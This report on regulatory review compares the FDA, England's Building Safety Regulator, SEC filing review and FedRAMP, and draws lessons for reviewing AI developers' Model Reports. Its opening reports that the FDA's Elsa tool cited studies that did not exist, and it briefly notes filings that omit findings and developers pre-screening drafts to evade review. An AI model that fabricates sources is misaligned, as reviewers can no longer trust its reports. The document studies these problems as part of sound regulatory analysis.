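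In July, current and former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist and misrepresented real ones. They said double-checking its output used up much of the time it was supposed to save. Elsa also couldn't open many of the documents that matter most in a review, including companies' submissions. FDA leaders replied that staff didn't have to use it, and acknowledged that, like other language models, it could make things up.

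These accounts came from a handful of people, and nobody published an error rate. They also describe the models of mid-2025, and AI has improved so much since then that they are a poor guide to how often a current model would invent a study. They are more useful for deciding which jobs to give a model. To find out what a summary left out, a reviewer has to read the whole document. If the tool instead flags a result on page 140 that seems to contradict the executive summary, the reviewer can check it in a minute or two, and a false alarm wastes little time.

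That kind of search would suit AI filings because hurried reviewers are worst at finding flaws that require combining several passages. A current model might have noticed that Anthropic's June summary left out the sevenfold result about compromised safety research. If the tool found no flaws, that would still prove little, since companies can run similar models on their own drafts and fix whatever the models find. The regulator would also need to choose its supplier carefully, because several of the companies that sell the best models also submit filings it has to review.

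## High-rise buildings in England: a new regulator and its backlog

England's Building Safety Regulator began approving high-rise designs in October 2023. Builders had never had to write this kind of submission, whereas American companies had filed 510(k)s for decades before the FDA changed the form. The regulator also borrowed most of its specialists from other organizations. Although the legal limit is 12 weeks, Housing Today (2026) reported that the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks by August 2025.

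### Approval before construction

The regulator exists because of the June 2017 fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block. The public inquiry found that builders could often choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient. The chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee recalled that finding in a speech reproduced in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). The Building Safety Act 2022 stopped builders from choosing their own checkers for higher-risk buildings, mostly residential blocks at least 18 meters or seven stories tall.

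Builders now have to pass three checks, called gateways. Gateway 1 covers fire safety in the planning application. At Gateway 2 the regulator must approve the design before construction starts, so that builders can't settle critical details on site. At Gateway 3 the regulator checks the finished building against the approved design before anyone moves in. The time limit at Gateway 2 is 12 weeks for new buildings and eight weeks for work on existing ones, such as replacing dangerous cladding.

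The law lists the documents an application needs, including a fire safety strategy and a declaration of competence, but it doesn't prescribe a form for the evidence. Building regulations mostly set outcomes and leave the method to the builder. Philip White, then chief inspector of buildings, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee on September 9, 2025, that one applicant had simply written, "It complies with the building regulations. That's all you need to know" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). White also cautioned against relying on a template that people could tick through, because buildings differ.

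### How 12 weeks became 43

The regulator assigned each application to a team of specialists led by one of its own staff. The specialists usually included a building inspector, a fire engineer and a structural engineer, who worked for local councils, fire services or private firms. Officials told the committee how long each step took, and their figures add up to roughly the length of the delay.

| Step | Weeks |
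|---|---|
| Completeness check, in autumn 2024 | 16 to 17 |
| Assembling the team | 6 |
| First assessment, about 40 hours of work | 8 or more |
| Three rounds of questions to the applicant | 12 to 18 |
| Total | 42 to 49 |

A staffing formula based on reviewer-hours would have missed most of this delay, because the applications spent nearly all of it waiting for specialists. The specialists had other employers and deadlines, and the regulator couldn't see their schedules.

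The regulator was also unlucky. In early 2024 two firms that checked buildings stopped providing the service, and about 50 of their projects passed to the regulator by law. It received none of the firms' records, so its teams had to start again from the design, even though some of the buildings were already built.

White and a colleague, Chris Griffin-McTiernan, put much of the blame on applicants. About 40% of applications failed the completeness check, which only compared the documents with a list taken from the law. That share had barely changed. The regulator fully assessed another 30% and rejected them, usually after at least three or four exchanges with the applicant. In some applications, the builder's own computer model showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits. Others had no calculations showing that the building would stand up.

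Builders complained that they didn't know what the regulator wanted, couldn't speak to the people assessing their designs, and got contradictory decisions on similar projects. White replied that the regulator had asked for examples of inconsistency and received very few. Both sides agreed that specialists were scarce. England had only about 600 building inspectors qualified to work on these buildings, and many of them were managers.

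The builders were clearly at fault for the smoke models, but it is harder to say who was to blame for the incomplete applications. If two in five applicants keep failing a simple check for two years, the regulator should suspect that its own instructions are part of the problem. Software that blocks incomplete filings might also have caught many of the gaps before anyone applied. In 2026, the committee's chair similarly said it was unreasonable to expect applicants to meet a standard without knowing how the regulator would assess it.

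White also said that the regulator could have met its deadlines far more often by rejecting weak applications early. It chose to keep asking for more information, so that homes would get built and repaired. An AI regulator that reports only how often it meets its deadlines would have the same incentive to reject quickly.

### A central team for new buildings

On August 4, 2025, the regulator began sending new-build applications to a central team, the Innovation Unit, whose specialists it could direct itself. It aimed to decide each application in 13 weeks. Later figures show a large improvement, but still well short of that target.

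| New buildings, 12 weeks to | Decisions | Approved | Median weeks to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, before the team's first results | – | 39% | 43 |
| March 29, 2026 (central team only) | 31 | 61% | 22 |
| June 28, 2026 | 37 | 89% | 22 |
| August 1, 2026 | 45 | 91% | 22 |
| November 1, 2026 | 42 | 95% | 20 |

The figures come from Housing Today, the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data March 2026* (2026), the Building Safety Regulator (2026) for June, the construction trade body FIS (2026) for August, and the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) for November. The later medians make the regulator look somewhat faster than it is because it began tracking complex cases separately, and those had a median of 32 weeks in June.

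Early reports about the team were too optimistic. Andy Roe, the regulator's incoming chair, said on October 28 that all of the team's applications were meeting or beating the deadline (House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). But the team had started only 12 weeks and one day earlier, so almost no application could yet have been late.

The central team probably didn't cause the whole drop from 43 weeks to 20, either. By September 2025 the regulator had cut the completeness check from 16 or 17 weeks to a few days. Together with the six weeks it no longer spent assembling a team, that would save about 22 weeks, nearly the whole improvement. If so, the technical review and the rounds of questions take about as long as they used to.

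The reviews still need a lot of people. From April to June 2026, 152 of the regulator's own staff and 493 outsiders worked on applications of all kinds, about 340 of them in a typical week. That is more than eight times the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit, though many of the outsiders spent only part of their time on applications. In those 12 weeks the regulator received 677 applications and decided 359.

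### Batches for engineering firms

For cladding repairs, the regulator started sending applications to large engineering firms in batches of 20 to 40, with one of its own staff overseeing the work. By May 2026, the median time from sending a case to a firm to getting back a full assessment was four weeks across all the main types of application, according to Glover in *Building Safety Regulator reports strong Gateway 2 approval numbers*. Under the old system, even a first assessment could take more than eight weeks.

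Total times improved much less. The median for cladding repairs was still 32 weeks in November, partly because the regulator was clearing old cases, but even applications from 2026 took 22 to 26 weeks. A four-week assessment can't account for most of that time. Sending work out in batches shortens the reading, but someone still has to get answers from the applicant and make a decision.

An AI regulator could send the biology sections of ten Model Reports to outside evaluators in one batch, which would let one specialist compare them. The regulator would have to choose the evaluators carefully, since some of the best qualified, such as METR, already work inside the AI companies.

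### Account managers

The regulator advertised for account managers in September 2025. Each handles all of a large developer's applications but does not decide them. The account manager should notice if two teams treat identical towers differently or if a developer repeatedly makes the same mistake. The Lords committee also wanted the same reviewers to handle similar buildings, according to SOCOTEC Building Control's *Building Safety Regulator delays Lords Committee report*.

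The regulator doesn't appear to have published results for account managers alone. Account managers also create a risk that the regulator's staff will act like consultants to the companies they regulate. The Grenfell inquiry had criticized building inspectors for this, so the new regulator at first limited contact between reviewers and designers. Griffin-McTiernan acknowledged that more conversation could blur the line between regulating and advising again. Written records of each conversation would help, as would moving account managers to another company every few years.

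### Guidance on what a good application contains

In summer 2025 the Construction Leadership Council, an industry group, published guidance it had written with the regulator. The regulator also put examples of good applications online. In June 2026 it added guidance for cladding repairs, explaining how much detail to give and where applicants commonly fell short.

The approval rate for cladding repairs was 48% over the winter, according to the Fire Protection Association's *BSR provides latest Gateway 2 data update* (2026). The rate had reached 85% by June 28, six days after the repair guidance came out, which was too soon for the guidance to have caused the rise. The guidance may have contributed to the later increase to 93% by November. The regulator also says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, but builders who prepare good applications may also have simpler projects or answer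 questions sooner.

Guidance has done little to fix incomplete applications for internal refurbishments. From April to June 2026, the regulator received 517 of these applications, and in the same period 299 were invalid or withdrawn. The numbers for new buildings were 57 and 17. Refurbishments range from a single kitchen to a hospital's fire doors, so many applicants may file once and never use what they learn. AI developers file repeatedly, which should make guidance more useful to them.

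The share of Gateway 1 applications that the regulator commented on or rejected fell from about 57% when the gateway started in 2021 to 17% four years later, which gives some reason for patience. But an AI regulator can't wait four years for developers to learn its form. Griffin-McTiernan said that the building regulator's staff track the first 20 applications after each new piece of guidance to see whether anything has changed. Doing the same would help an AI regulator find out sooner whether its guidance is working. In August 2026, Oram was still calling for clearer guidance and more consistent decisions from the building regulator (*Gateway approvals*, 2026).

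### Approval with conditions

Under "approval with requirements", a builder can start construction before giving the regulator some of the details. If the builder never supplies them, the regulator can refuse to let anyone move in. In November 2025 the Building Safety Regulator judged at least nine old cases ready for this route, according to its *Building control approval application data November 2025* (2025). It was also preparing guidance that would let builders get their foundations approved before the design above ground. The Lords committee welcomed this more gradual approach. It thought the regulator had overcorrected by demanding full designs even for features that weren't critical to safety.

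The regulator's headline figures combine conditional and full approvals. An application that the regulator would once have refused over a missing detail can now count as approved, so the approval rate can rise even if the designs are no better.

This seems a sensible way to handle an AI submission with one weak section. The regulator could accept the report and give the company 30 days to supply, say, the missing tests of a safeguard. Unlike a building that stays empty until its last document arrives, the AI model would be in use from the first day, so the condition would need its own penalty, such as a limit on sales if the company misses the deadline.

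### The move out of the Health and Safety Executive

The regulator began as part of the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety across Britain. It became a separate body on January 27, 2026, and staff formally transferred in June, according to *Progress report September 2026* (2026) from the housing ministry, MHCLG. The regulator now has its own board, and Roe expected it to benefit from concentrating on a single subject. Nobody can separate the effect of the move from that of the other changes, because the central team had already been working for almost six months.

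The regulator now answers to the ministry that wants 1.5 million new homes by 2029. The minister told the committee that the Act protects the regulator's independence. This protection should cover decisions on individual buildings, but it may not shield reviewers from general pressure to approve more. The regulator's November figures appeared under a headline about approving nine in ten applications and clearing 19,400 homes.

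### Whether faster reviews are still strict

Refusals fell from 61% to 5% of new-build decisions in about 15 months. Better applications, conditional approvals or more lenient reviewers could explain this. American patent examiners approved more applications when they had less time, so a rising approval rate isn't reassuring by itself.

The approval rate also leaves out invalid and withdrawn applications. In the 12 weeks to August 1, the regulator approved 82% of the 340 applications it decided, but another 300 were invalid or withdrawn. Counting those, it approved about 44%. It still turns many applications away, but mostly for missing documents, which doesn't show how carefully it examines the designs it accepts.

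Evidence from finished buildings will take longer. According to Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly*, no new building that passed Gateway 2 has reached Gateway 3, and the regulator expects the first application in April 2027. The Gateway 3 check is meant to confirm that the builder followed the approved design, so it could easily miss a flaw in the design itself. Roofing Today's *Gateway 2 approvals gain momentum* reported that inspectors have found a small number of sites where the work departed from the approved plans, but these construction faults provide little evidence about the quality of the reviews.

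There is better evidence that strict reviews are worth having. Roe told the committee that about half of 34 recently built projects, inherited from private checkers that had closed, were unsafe. Approving them quickly would have put people in danger.

Delay is also dangerous when the application is for a repair. The Lords committee welcomed the extra scrutiny but called the delays "unacceptable" because they left residents waiting for dangerous cladding to be removed, according to Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025). One leaseholder told the committee that residents of her building, which had needed work since 2019, had "quite simply had enough". Roe accepted that resident-run management companies needed far more support. AI regulators will face a smaller version of this problem when a company wants to fix a faulty safeguard.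 They should have a faster route for such fixes, with a full review afterwards.

Builders rushed to file before a new tax on development took effect on October 1, 2026. New high-rise applications rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to six in October. By November 1 the regulator had 183 new-build cases open. At its recent pace of 42 decisions every 12 weeks, deciding them all would take about a year. Some will be invalid or withdrawn, but a median time of 20 weeks will be hard to maintain without more staff or shorter reviews.

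If reviews get shorter, the regulator could check what they miss without waiting for the buildings to be finished. It could pick 20 approved designs at random and have a second team review each from scratch, without seeing the first team's conclusions. A first assessment takes about 40 hours, so this would take about 800 hours, a little over half a reviewer's working year.

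## Company reports to the US securities regulator: choosing which to read

England's building regulator has to assess every high-rise design it receives, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what companies tell investors, has too few staff to read every annual report that closely. More than 7,400 companies file reports with it regularly, and just under 300 employees run its reviews of those reports, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025).

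The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandal at Enron, requires the SEC to review each company at least once every three years. It also requires the SEC to consider certain risk factors when deciding which companies to review more often. Staff call the reviews that meet the three-year minimum "required" and the additional ones "elective".

In most reviews, an accountant reads only the latest financial statements and related disclosures, then checks what the company has filed since. Accountants and lawyers read the whole annual report only in limited cases. Two of the nine industry offices, those covering energy and life sciences, completed no full reviews of annual reports in fiscal 2023 or 2024.

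In those two years, the staff completed 6,695 annual report reviews, or about 3,350 a year. Reviewing every company once in three years would take about 2,470 a year, so roughly a quarter of the reviews went beyond the legal minimum. The staff also screened 9,531 filings for share offerings, mergers and shareholder votes, and reviewed 3,352 of them. With 1,400 productive hours each a year, as assumed earlier, the 300 employees could have spent an average of at most 84 hours on each review. The real average must be lower, because some employees were managers and screening took time too.

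### Signals that don't depend on the report

The Act names five risk factors and lets the SEC add others. An AI regulator could look for similar signals.

| Factor in the Act | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The company has materially corrected past results | It has corrected an earlier safety report |
| Its share price is unusually volatile | Its models' scores on outside tests have jumped |
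| It is among the largest by market value | It has the most capable or most widely used model |
| It is an emerging company with an unusual ratio of share price to earnings | It is a new developer whose models have improved faster than its safety team has grown |
| Its operations significantly affect a sector of the economy | Hospitals, banks or power companies rely on its model |

An official can look up a company's share price without opening its annual report, and the company can't change the price by rewording a paragraph. This makes share price a better signal for choosing which reports to read than a developer's own admission of doubt, because choosing reports that admit doubt punishes candor. Using corrections as a signal has some of the same weakness, since a regulator that investigates every developer that corrects a report will discourage others from making corrections.

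### A secret rule that staff hadn't finished writing

The SEC does not publish its selection criteria beyond the factors in the Act. Its *Filing Review Process* explains that this is to protect "the integrity and effectiveness of the selective review process". Companies therefore know that a volatile share price can prompt a review, but not how volatile it must be.

The regulator's staff had no precise criteria for choosing which reports to review. The inspector general found that their guidance on the risk factors had been a draft since May 2017 and covered only market value. Nobody had defined "significant volatility". Only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had chosen a company for an elective review. The program's leaders replied that office managers had extensive experience of judging risk. That may be true, and companies probably find an experienced person's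 judgment harder to predict than a formula. But unless the offices record their reasons, nobody can check whether those reasons lead them to the filings with problems.

A regulator can give its staff a written rule for choosing which filings to read and still keep it secret from companies. It could then pick some filings at random and compare how often reviewers find a serious problem in the random group and in the group chosen by the rule. The SEC's required reviews wouldn't be a fair comparison group, because staff may already have picked the riskier companies for elective reviews. The SEC agreed to require staff to record their reasons for these choices, with a target date of February 2026.

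Choosing some filings at random also protects against companies that work out the triage rule. In the invented example at the start, once companies had learned the rule, the office did worse than it would have by choosing at random. If one full review in five goes to a randomly chosen filing, a company can reduce its chance of a full review but can't eliminate it. The three-year rule also guarantees some attention, but companies can partly predict when it will come.

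Companies try to predict what the SEC will question. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) reports an interview with a director at one of the four biggest accounting firms. The firm kept a database of the SEC's past questions and used it to model how likely a client's report was to attract new ones.

### Comment letters that anyone can read

When reviewers want an explanation or a correction, they send the company a comment letter, and the company normally has ten days to reply or ask for more time. Reviews took about 48 days on average from 2019 to 2023, according to Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*. The SEC later publishes the letters and replies online. But many reviews end without a letter, according to Audit Analytics, so outsiders can't tell whether a company with no letter passed its review or hasn't been reviewed.

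Publishing review letters lets a small staff influence companies it hasn't reviewed, because those companies can read the letter sent to a competitor and fix the same fault in their own reports. It also lets outsiders study the reviewers. The drawback is that companies learn which wording passes review.

These benefits depend on prompt publication. Dunshee (2026) reported in *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* that the letters were about five months behind in March 2026, partly because staff had to remove details such as bank account numbers by hand. *Do Delayed Staff Comment Letter Releases Enhance Insider Trading Risks?* (2026) quotes the newsletter writer Olga Usvyatsky's warning that late letters may become "historical artifacts rather than a timely alert". The delay also gives executives more time to sell shares before investors learn of the SEC's questions, and earlier research found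 insiders selling before letters came out.

An AI regulator could avoid much of this delay by making companies put confidential details in a separate attachment. The EU's AI Office could publish its questions about Model Reports even though most of the reports' contents stay private. It would have to leave out any question that pointed attackers to a weakness.

### What busy reviewers drop first

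More than 70% of the companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports arrive close together. Gunny and Hermis (2020), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, found that when the staff were busy, they sent fewer comment letters, took longer to send them and concentrated on the most severe cases. They found no evidence that the staff missed more of the serious problems.

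This finding is more encouraging than the evidence on patents. One likely reason is that a patent examiner has to decide every application, while SEC staff can skip a minor question and spend the time on a major one. But the finding can't cover serious problems that nobody discovered. For an AI model, a late letter could be nearly as bad as no letter, since the model may already have a successor.

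The staff can plan for the busy season, but share offerings and acquisitions arrive unpredictably and compete with annual reports for the same reviewers. In *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020) hypothesized that a surge in these filings makes the comment letters on annual reports worse.

By the time the autumn 2025 government shutdown ended in November, it had created a backlog of more than 1,000 registration statements, the documents companies file before selling new securities. New filers were waiting about 70 days for their first comments. The staff cut this to about 30 days by March, sending first comments on over 600 filings in four months, about twice as many as a year earlier. To do this, they paused reviews of annual reports. Companies will complain about delays in selling shares but have no reason to complain when their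 annual reports go unread. The staff have since restarted these reviews and say they will meet the three-year requirement, but with fewer reviews than in earlier years.

The division that runs the reviews also lost 58 of its 429 employees, or 14%, in the year after fiscal 2024 ended, according to *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. By the time of the inspector general's audit, the review program had lost or was about to lose 27 of its 299 people.

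If the program did only the legal minimum of about 2,470 reviews a year, that would be about 26% fewer than in 2023 and 2024. All of the lost reviews would be elective ones, which staff choose because of risk. A law that sets a minimum frequency for AI reviews should therefore also reserve some reviewer-hours for filings that look dangerous.

### Why the risk sections are long and vague

Since 2005, most companies have had to describe their most significant risks in a section of the annual report. The SEC wants these descriptions to be concise and specific to the company. An SEC reviewer told Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, that a warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic". The warning did disclose a risk, but almost any company with a pension plan could have written it.

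Lawsuits are one reason for this style. A 1995 law protects companies' forecasts from some shareholder suits if "meaningful" warnings accompany them. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the required risk section may supply those warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* covers 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on a company's warnings. Judges were less likely to find the warnings inadequate if they were longer and less specific. One judge noted with approval that Motorola's warnings filled more than eight pages.

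SEC reviewers also encourage longer risk sections. The same researchers read 200 comment letters about these sections and found that reviewers asked the company to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in only seven. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk that later causes a loss, but rarely for including one that never does.

The researchers also tested whether standard wording helps companies avoid questions. Across 33,725 annual reports, they measured how much of each risk section consisted of sentences built from three-word phrases common in the company's industry. Reports with more standard wording drew fewer letters about risk, but the effect was tiny. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of the scale lowered the chance of a letter by about 0.5%. The effect disappeared when they instead counted phrases common across the whole economy. The most likely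 explanation is that reviewers who specialize in an industry get used to how its companies write, though a correlation can't prove that.

*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) reports that companies facing greater risks disclose more of them, and give more space to the kinds they face. A reviewer can therefore learn something from which risks a company writes about at length, even if the sentences are dull.

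### How much specific wording helps

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money, then divided the count by the number of words to measure specificity. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft" scores higher than a sentence that names neither the region nor the supplier. The average risk section had about five such items per 100 words, a lower rate than the rest of the annual report.

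Investors reacted more strongly when the section was more specific. Across 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, share prices tended to move an extra 0.08 percentage points, up or down, in the three days around filing for each standard deviation increase in specificity. This is small compared with the average movement of about 4%. The researchers also compared each company's 2006 specificity score with its price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and found no link. This makes it less likely that companies with specific reports are simply those whose share prices move more anyway.

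The study also used 627 observations from Morgan Stanley, whose analysts give a best-case and a worst-case value for each share. A wide gap between the two should mean that the price is hard to predict, and it did for companies with very specific risk sections, but not for those with very vague ones. This is the more useful result for a regulator, because an analyst judging a company's risks does work closer to a reviewer's.

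Companies that spent heavily on research wrote less specifically, probably to avoid helping competitors. AI developers have the same worry about public system cards, but it is a weaker excuse for vagueness in a confidential Model Report. In the market results, numbers mattered more than names. An AI form could therefore ask for the date of a test, the number of attempts and the failure rate, which a company can't supply in standard phrases.

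A specificity score would work for triage only while companies didn't know about it, since anyone can add dates and place names to an uninformative paragraph. Detail can also mislead readers. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which specific accounts of what might cause a problem made people more willing to invest, while specific accounts of its consequences made them less willing. A detailed account of how a safeguard might fail could similarly reassure a reviewer, even if it included little about what would happen next.

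### The two-page summary and newer proposals

In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long risk sections by requiring companies to add a summary of no more than two pages if the section runs over 15. It also told companies to put risks that could apply to any business at the end of the section, under a separate heading.

The rule doesn't appear to have made the sections short. *One Idea To Fix The SEC's Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Hakki, Nallengara and Ebersole, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said a discussion once meant to take two or three pages had become one of the longest parts of a typical annual report. The sections might have grown even longer without the rule. But having to write two more pages gives a company little reason to shorten a 40-page section, especially if it believes that those 40 pages protect it in court.

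A summary can still save a reviewer time, regardless of changes to the rest of the document. Every AI filing, however long, should probably have to include one that covers only what is new or unusual about the model. Otherwise, companies could fill the summary with the same generic risks.

Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reported that Atkins blamed the length on companies' need "to guard against hindsight litigation". He suggested a shared list of common risks that companies could refer to instead of repeating, and legal protection for companies that don't warn about the effects of widely known events (Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also wants legal protection of this kind. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes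 Safe Harbor Debate*, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, objected that when many companies face the same risk, investors most need to know how exposed each one is and what it plans to do.

Norges Bank's objection matters for AI filings too. A shared list of risks could spare every developer from explaining that language models make mistakes. All the leading developers also face the risk of model theft, but their defenses may differ greatly, so each would still have to describe its own.

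A May 2026 SEC proposal would instead let about 81% of the American companies it analyzed leave risk factors out of their periodic reports, according to a comment letter from the law professor Georgiev (2026), who opposes the proposal in its current form. Reviewers would have less to read, but they would also have fewer disclosed risks to compare with what later goes wrong.

### Tags that software can read

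Companies also have to attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their accounts, a requirement the SEC began phasing in during 2009. The tags let software find a company's revenue without a person looking for the page. This ought to help with triage, because a computer can calculate the same ratio for thousands of companies and list those with unusual results.

There is little public evidence that automation has made the SEC's reviews better or faster. In 2022 a contractor recommended that the SEC use machine learning to assign filings, screen some of them and document the reviews. Many of the contractor's recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025. The inspector general surveyed the staff that year, and some suggested automating the collection of financial ratios, which tagged accounts should have made easy long before. Only 24 of the 109 who responded thought that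 any of the filing process could be automated, though 49 gave examples of what might be. The staff insisted that people would still have to make the judgments.

An AI regulator that asks for test results as data, as cloud security officials have begun to do, should also budget for software to process them. The software will probably help less with the written argument, which is harder to compare across companies than a revenue figure.

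### A dozen developers instead of 7,400 companies

Each of the SEC's nine industry offices covers more than 800 companies on average. A reviewer who has read 50 banks' accounts will notice when the fifty-first values its loans oddly. But only about a dozen companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they differ in what they build, how they test it and whether they let others download it. If one describes its safeguards unusually, the reviewer can't easily tell whether that is a warning sign or just how the company works. With so few companies, it would also take many years to learn statistically which signals predict a bad filing. The best comparison is often with the same developer's earlier reports, which is how the Simula team noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details.

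The SEC also has more outside help. Independent auditors examine companies' annual accounts before its staff see them, and investors and journalists read the reports too. Few outsiders will see a full Model Report, and Illinois won't require audits of developers until 2028. If the SEC misses a false statement by one of 7,400 companies, that company's investors can lose a lot of money, but a dangerous flaw missed in one of a dozen leading AI models could harm people who have never used it.

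There are so few AI developers that a regulator could review them all. Three reviewers with the right expertise could give each of a dozen companies one full review a year. The regulator would still have to choose which of each company's models, updates and report chapters to examine. It could review the main argument in every report and pick one other chapter, such as biology or security, to examine closely. It would tell the company which chapter it had picked only after the company had submitted the whole report.

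## Cloud security approvals in the United States: data in place of documents

The SEC saves its reviewers' time by choosing which reports to read. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for US government agencies, is trying to replace much of the written reports it reviews with data that software can check. It announced the plan in March 2025, soon after losing about four-fifths of its workforce.

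A cloud service runs on its provider's computers, so an agency that keeps court records there depends on security it can't easily inspect. Agencies used to vet each service separately. FedRAMP, which began in 2011 and belongs to the General Services Administration (GSA), lets them share one review.

### A security plan of 1,000 pages

Under the old process, called Rev5, the provider writes a security plan explaining how it meets each item in a federal catalog of security controls. An outside firm audits the service, an agency that wants to use it reviews the results, and FedRAMP does a final review. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* lists 156 controls for low-risk services, 323 for moderate and 410 for high under the 2023 version of the rules. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) reports that the plan often runs from 800 to more than 1,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading 1,000 pages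 takes about 33 hours.

GAO's *Cloud Security* reports cost estimates from eight providers, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Agencies that sponsored a service mostly reported costs between $69,000 and $400,000. These figures are rough because some providers included the cost of rebuilding their systems and others counted little more than the auditor's fee. Two providers complained that auditors interpreted the same requirements differently.

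By late 2024, FedRAMP's final approvals were taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and the office planned to finish only 50 in the coming year, according to FedRAMP (2025). FedRAMP had approved little more than 350 services in its first 13 years.

Then it lost most of its people.

| Date | People in the FedRAMP office |
|---|---|
| Before the 2025 cuts | Nearly 100, most of them contractors |
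| March 2025 | About 18 |
| July 2025 | 20 |
| September 2025 | 28, with a goal of 43 |
| March 2026 | About two dozen |

FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million, and then to $10 million. These figures come from MeriTalk (a government technology news site), Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025), and a ProPublica investigation. FedRAMP also began canceling its monthly meetings with providers it had already approved, according to MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled*.

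### How the backlog disappeared

The smaller office cleared the backlog within months. By July 2025 it had approved 114 services that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, according to GSA (2025). It finished the fiscal year in September with 144 approvals, and its final reviews were taking less than 30 days.

The new data format can't explain most of this, because 131 of the 144 services went through the old process. FedRAMP gave two other reasons. It moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its board let reviewers check whether agencies had enough information to decide for themselves, which was easier than trying to eliminate all risk, as they had before.

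Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that FedRAMP's job is to check whether a provider has supplied enough information, not to decide whether the service is secure enough. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the White House's 2024 policy for the program, objected that the public expects more than that when something goes wrong.

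GSA's division of labor is reasonable if agencies then study the information, but ProPublica found that they often lack the staff to do so. If so, FedRAMP has cleared its queue partly by leaving the hardest question to agencies that may not have time to answer it. An AI regulator that reports faster reviews should also have to say whether its reviewers are still answering the same question.

### Indicators in place of controls

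FedRAMP 20x, the new process, asks providers to meet a list of Key Security Indicators. Each one describes a security capability, such as logging every change to the service, in a sentence or two. The first pilot had 51 indicators, and the list in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has more than 40. Providers have more requirements to meet than the list shows, because FedRAMP turned ten former indicators into separate rules that still apply.

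The larger change is that providers write programs to collect evidence from the running service and update it continuously, instead of relying on a written plan and a yearly audit. FedRAMP wanted software to eventually check at least 80% of the requirements. In the second pilot, it required automated checks for at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

### How a company shows that its logins are secure

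One indicator covers how people log in. It calls for secure passwordless methods where feasible, such as a physical key, and otherwise for a strong password and a second step that a fake website can't capture. FedRAMP links this indicator to 17 controls in the old catalog.

Under the old process, an auditor might have accepted a screenshot showing that the second login step was switched on. Ryan Hoesing, FedRAMP's chief of staff, said in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust* that the better question is what percentage of logins use that step each day. A company could answer with a short program that retrieves the day's records from its login system, sorts them by method and calculates the percentage.

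The company files the result in a Security Decision Record, which has one version for people and one for software. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires the outside assessor's findings, any reply from the company, and the date and source of the latest update. Schellman, an assessment firm, notes that companies still have to explain in plain language how they meet every rule and indicator. A company must have checked the status of its service within the seven days before it applies.

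Since July 2026, companies have been able to use a free tool on FedRAMP's website to check that the software version follows the required structure. Much like the FDA's eSTAR form, the tool checks completeness without using any reviewer time. It can't verify the numbers in the file.

Suppose a service has 10,000 logins a day and 9,990 of them use an approved method. The company reports 99.9%, but if the other ten are administrators using an old emergency account, an attacker needs only that account. Worse, the program that calculates the percentage might count only logins through the main page, miss the emergency account and report 100%. A reviewer can't tell this from the percentage, so someone has to read the program and check which logins it leaves out.

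Hoesing's measure answers the complaint that automated evidence shows only that a setting is on. It works well for logins because they happen all day and the system records each one. It works less well for rare events, such as disaster recovery, where the company has to run a test.

Some indicators would be difficult to measure. Roughly half require the company to keep reviewing something, such as its procedures for handling incidents. A log can prove that a review took place, but not that it was careful. Another indicator requires continuing proof that executives support security. A company could report, in machine-readable form, how many security meetings its executives attended each month, but attendance alone wouldn't show that they supported security.

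### What reviewers still read in the pilots

FedRAMP ran two pilots before it opened the process to everyone.

| Stage | Submissions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, April to September 2025 | 26 complete packages | 13 reviews finished by the end |
| Second pilot, November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 that qualified | First approvals on March 6, six more by April 27 |
| Full process, open since August 2026 | Nearly 100 products in progress | Eight approvals by November 3 |

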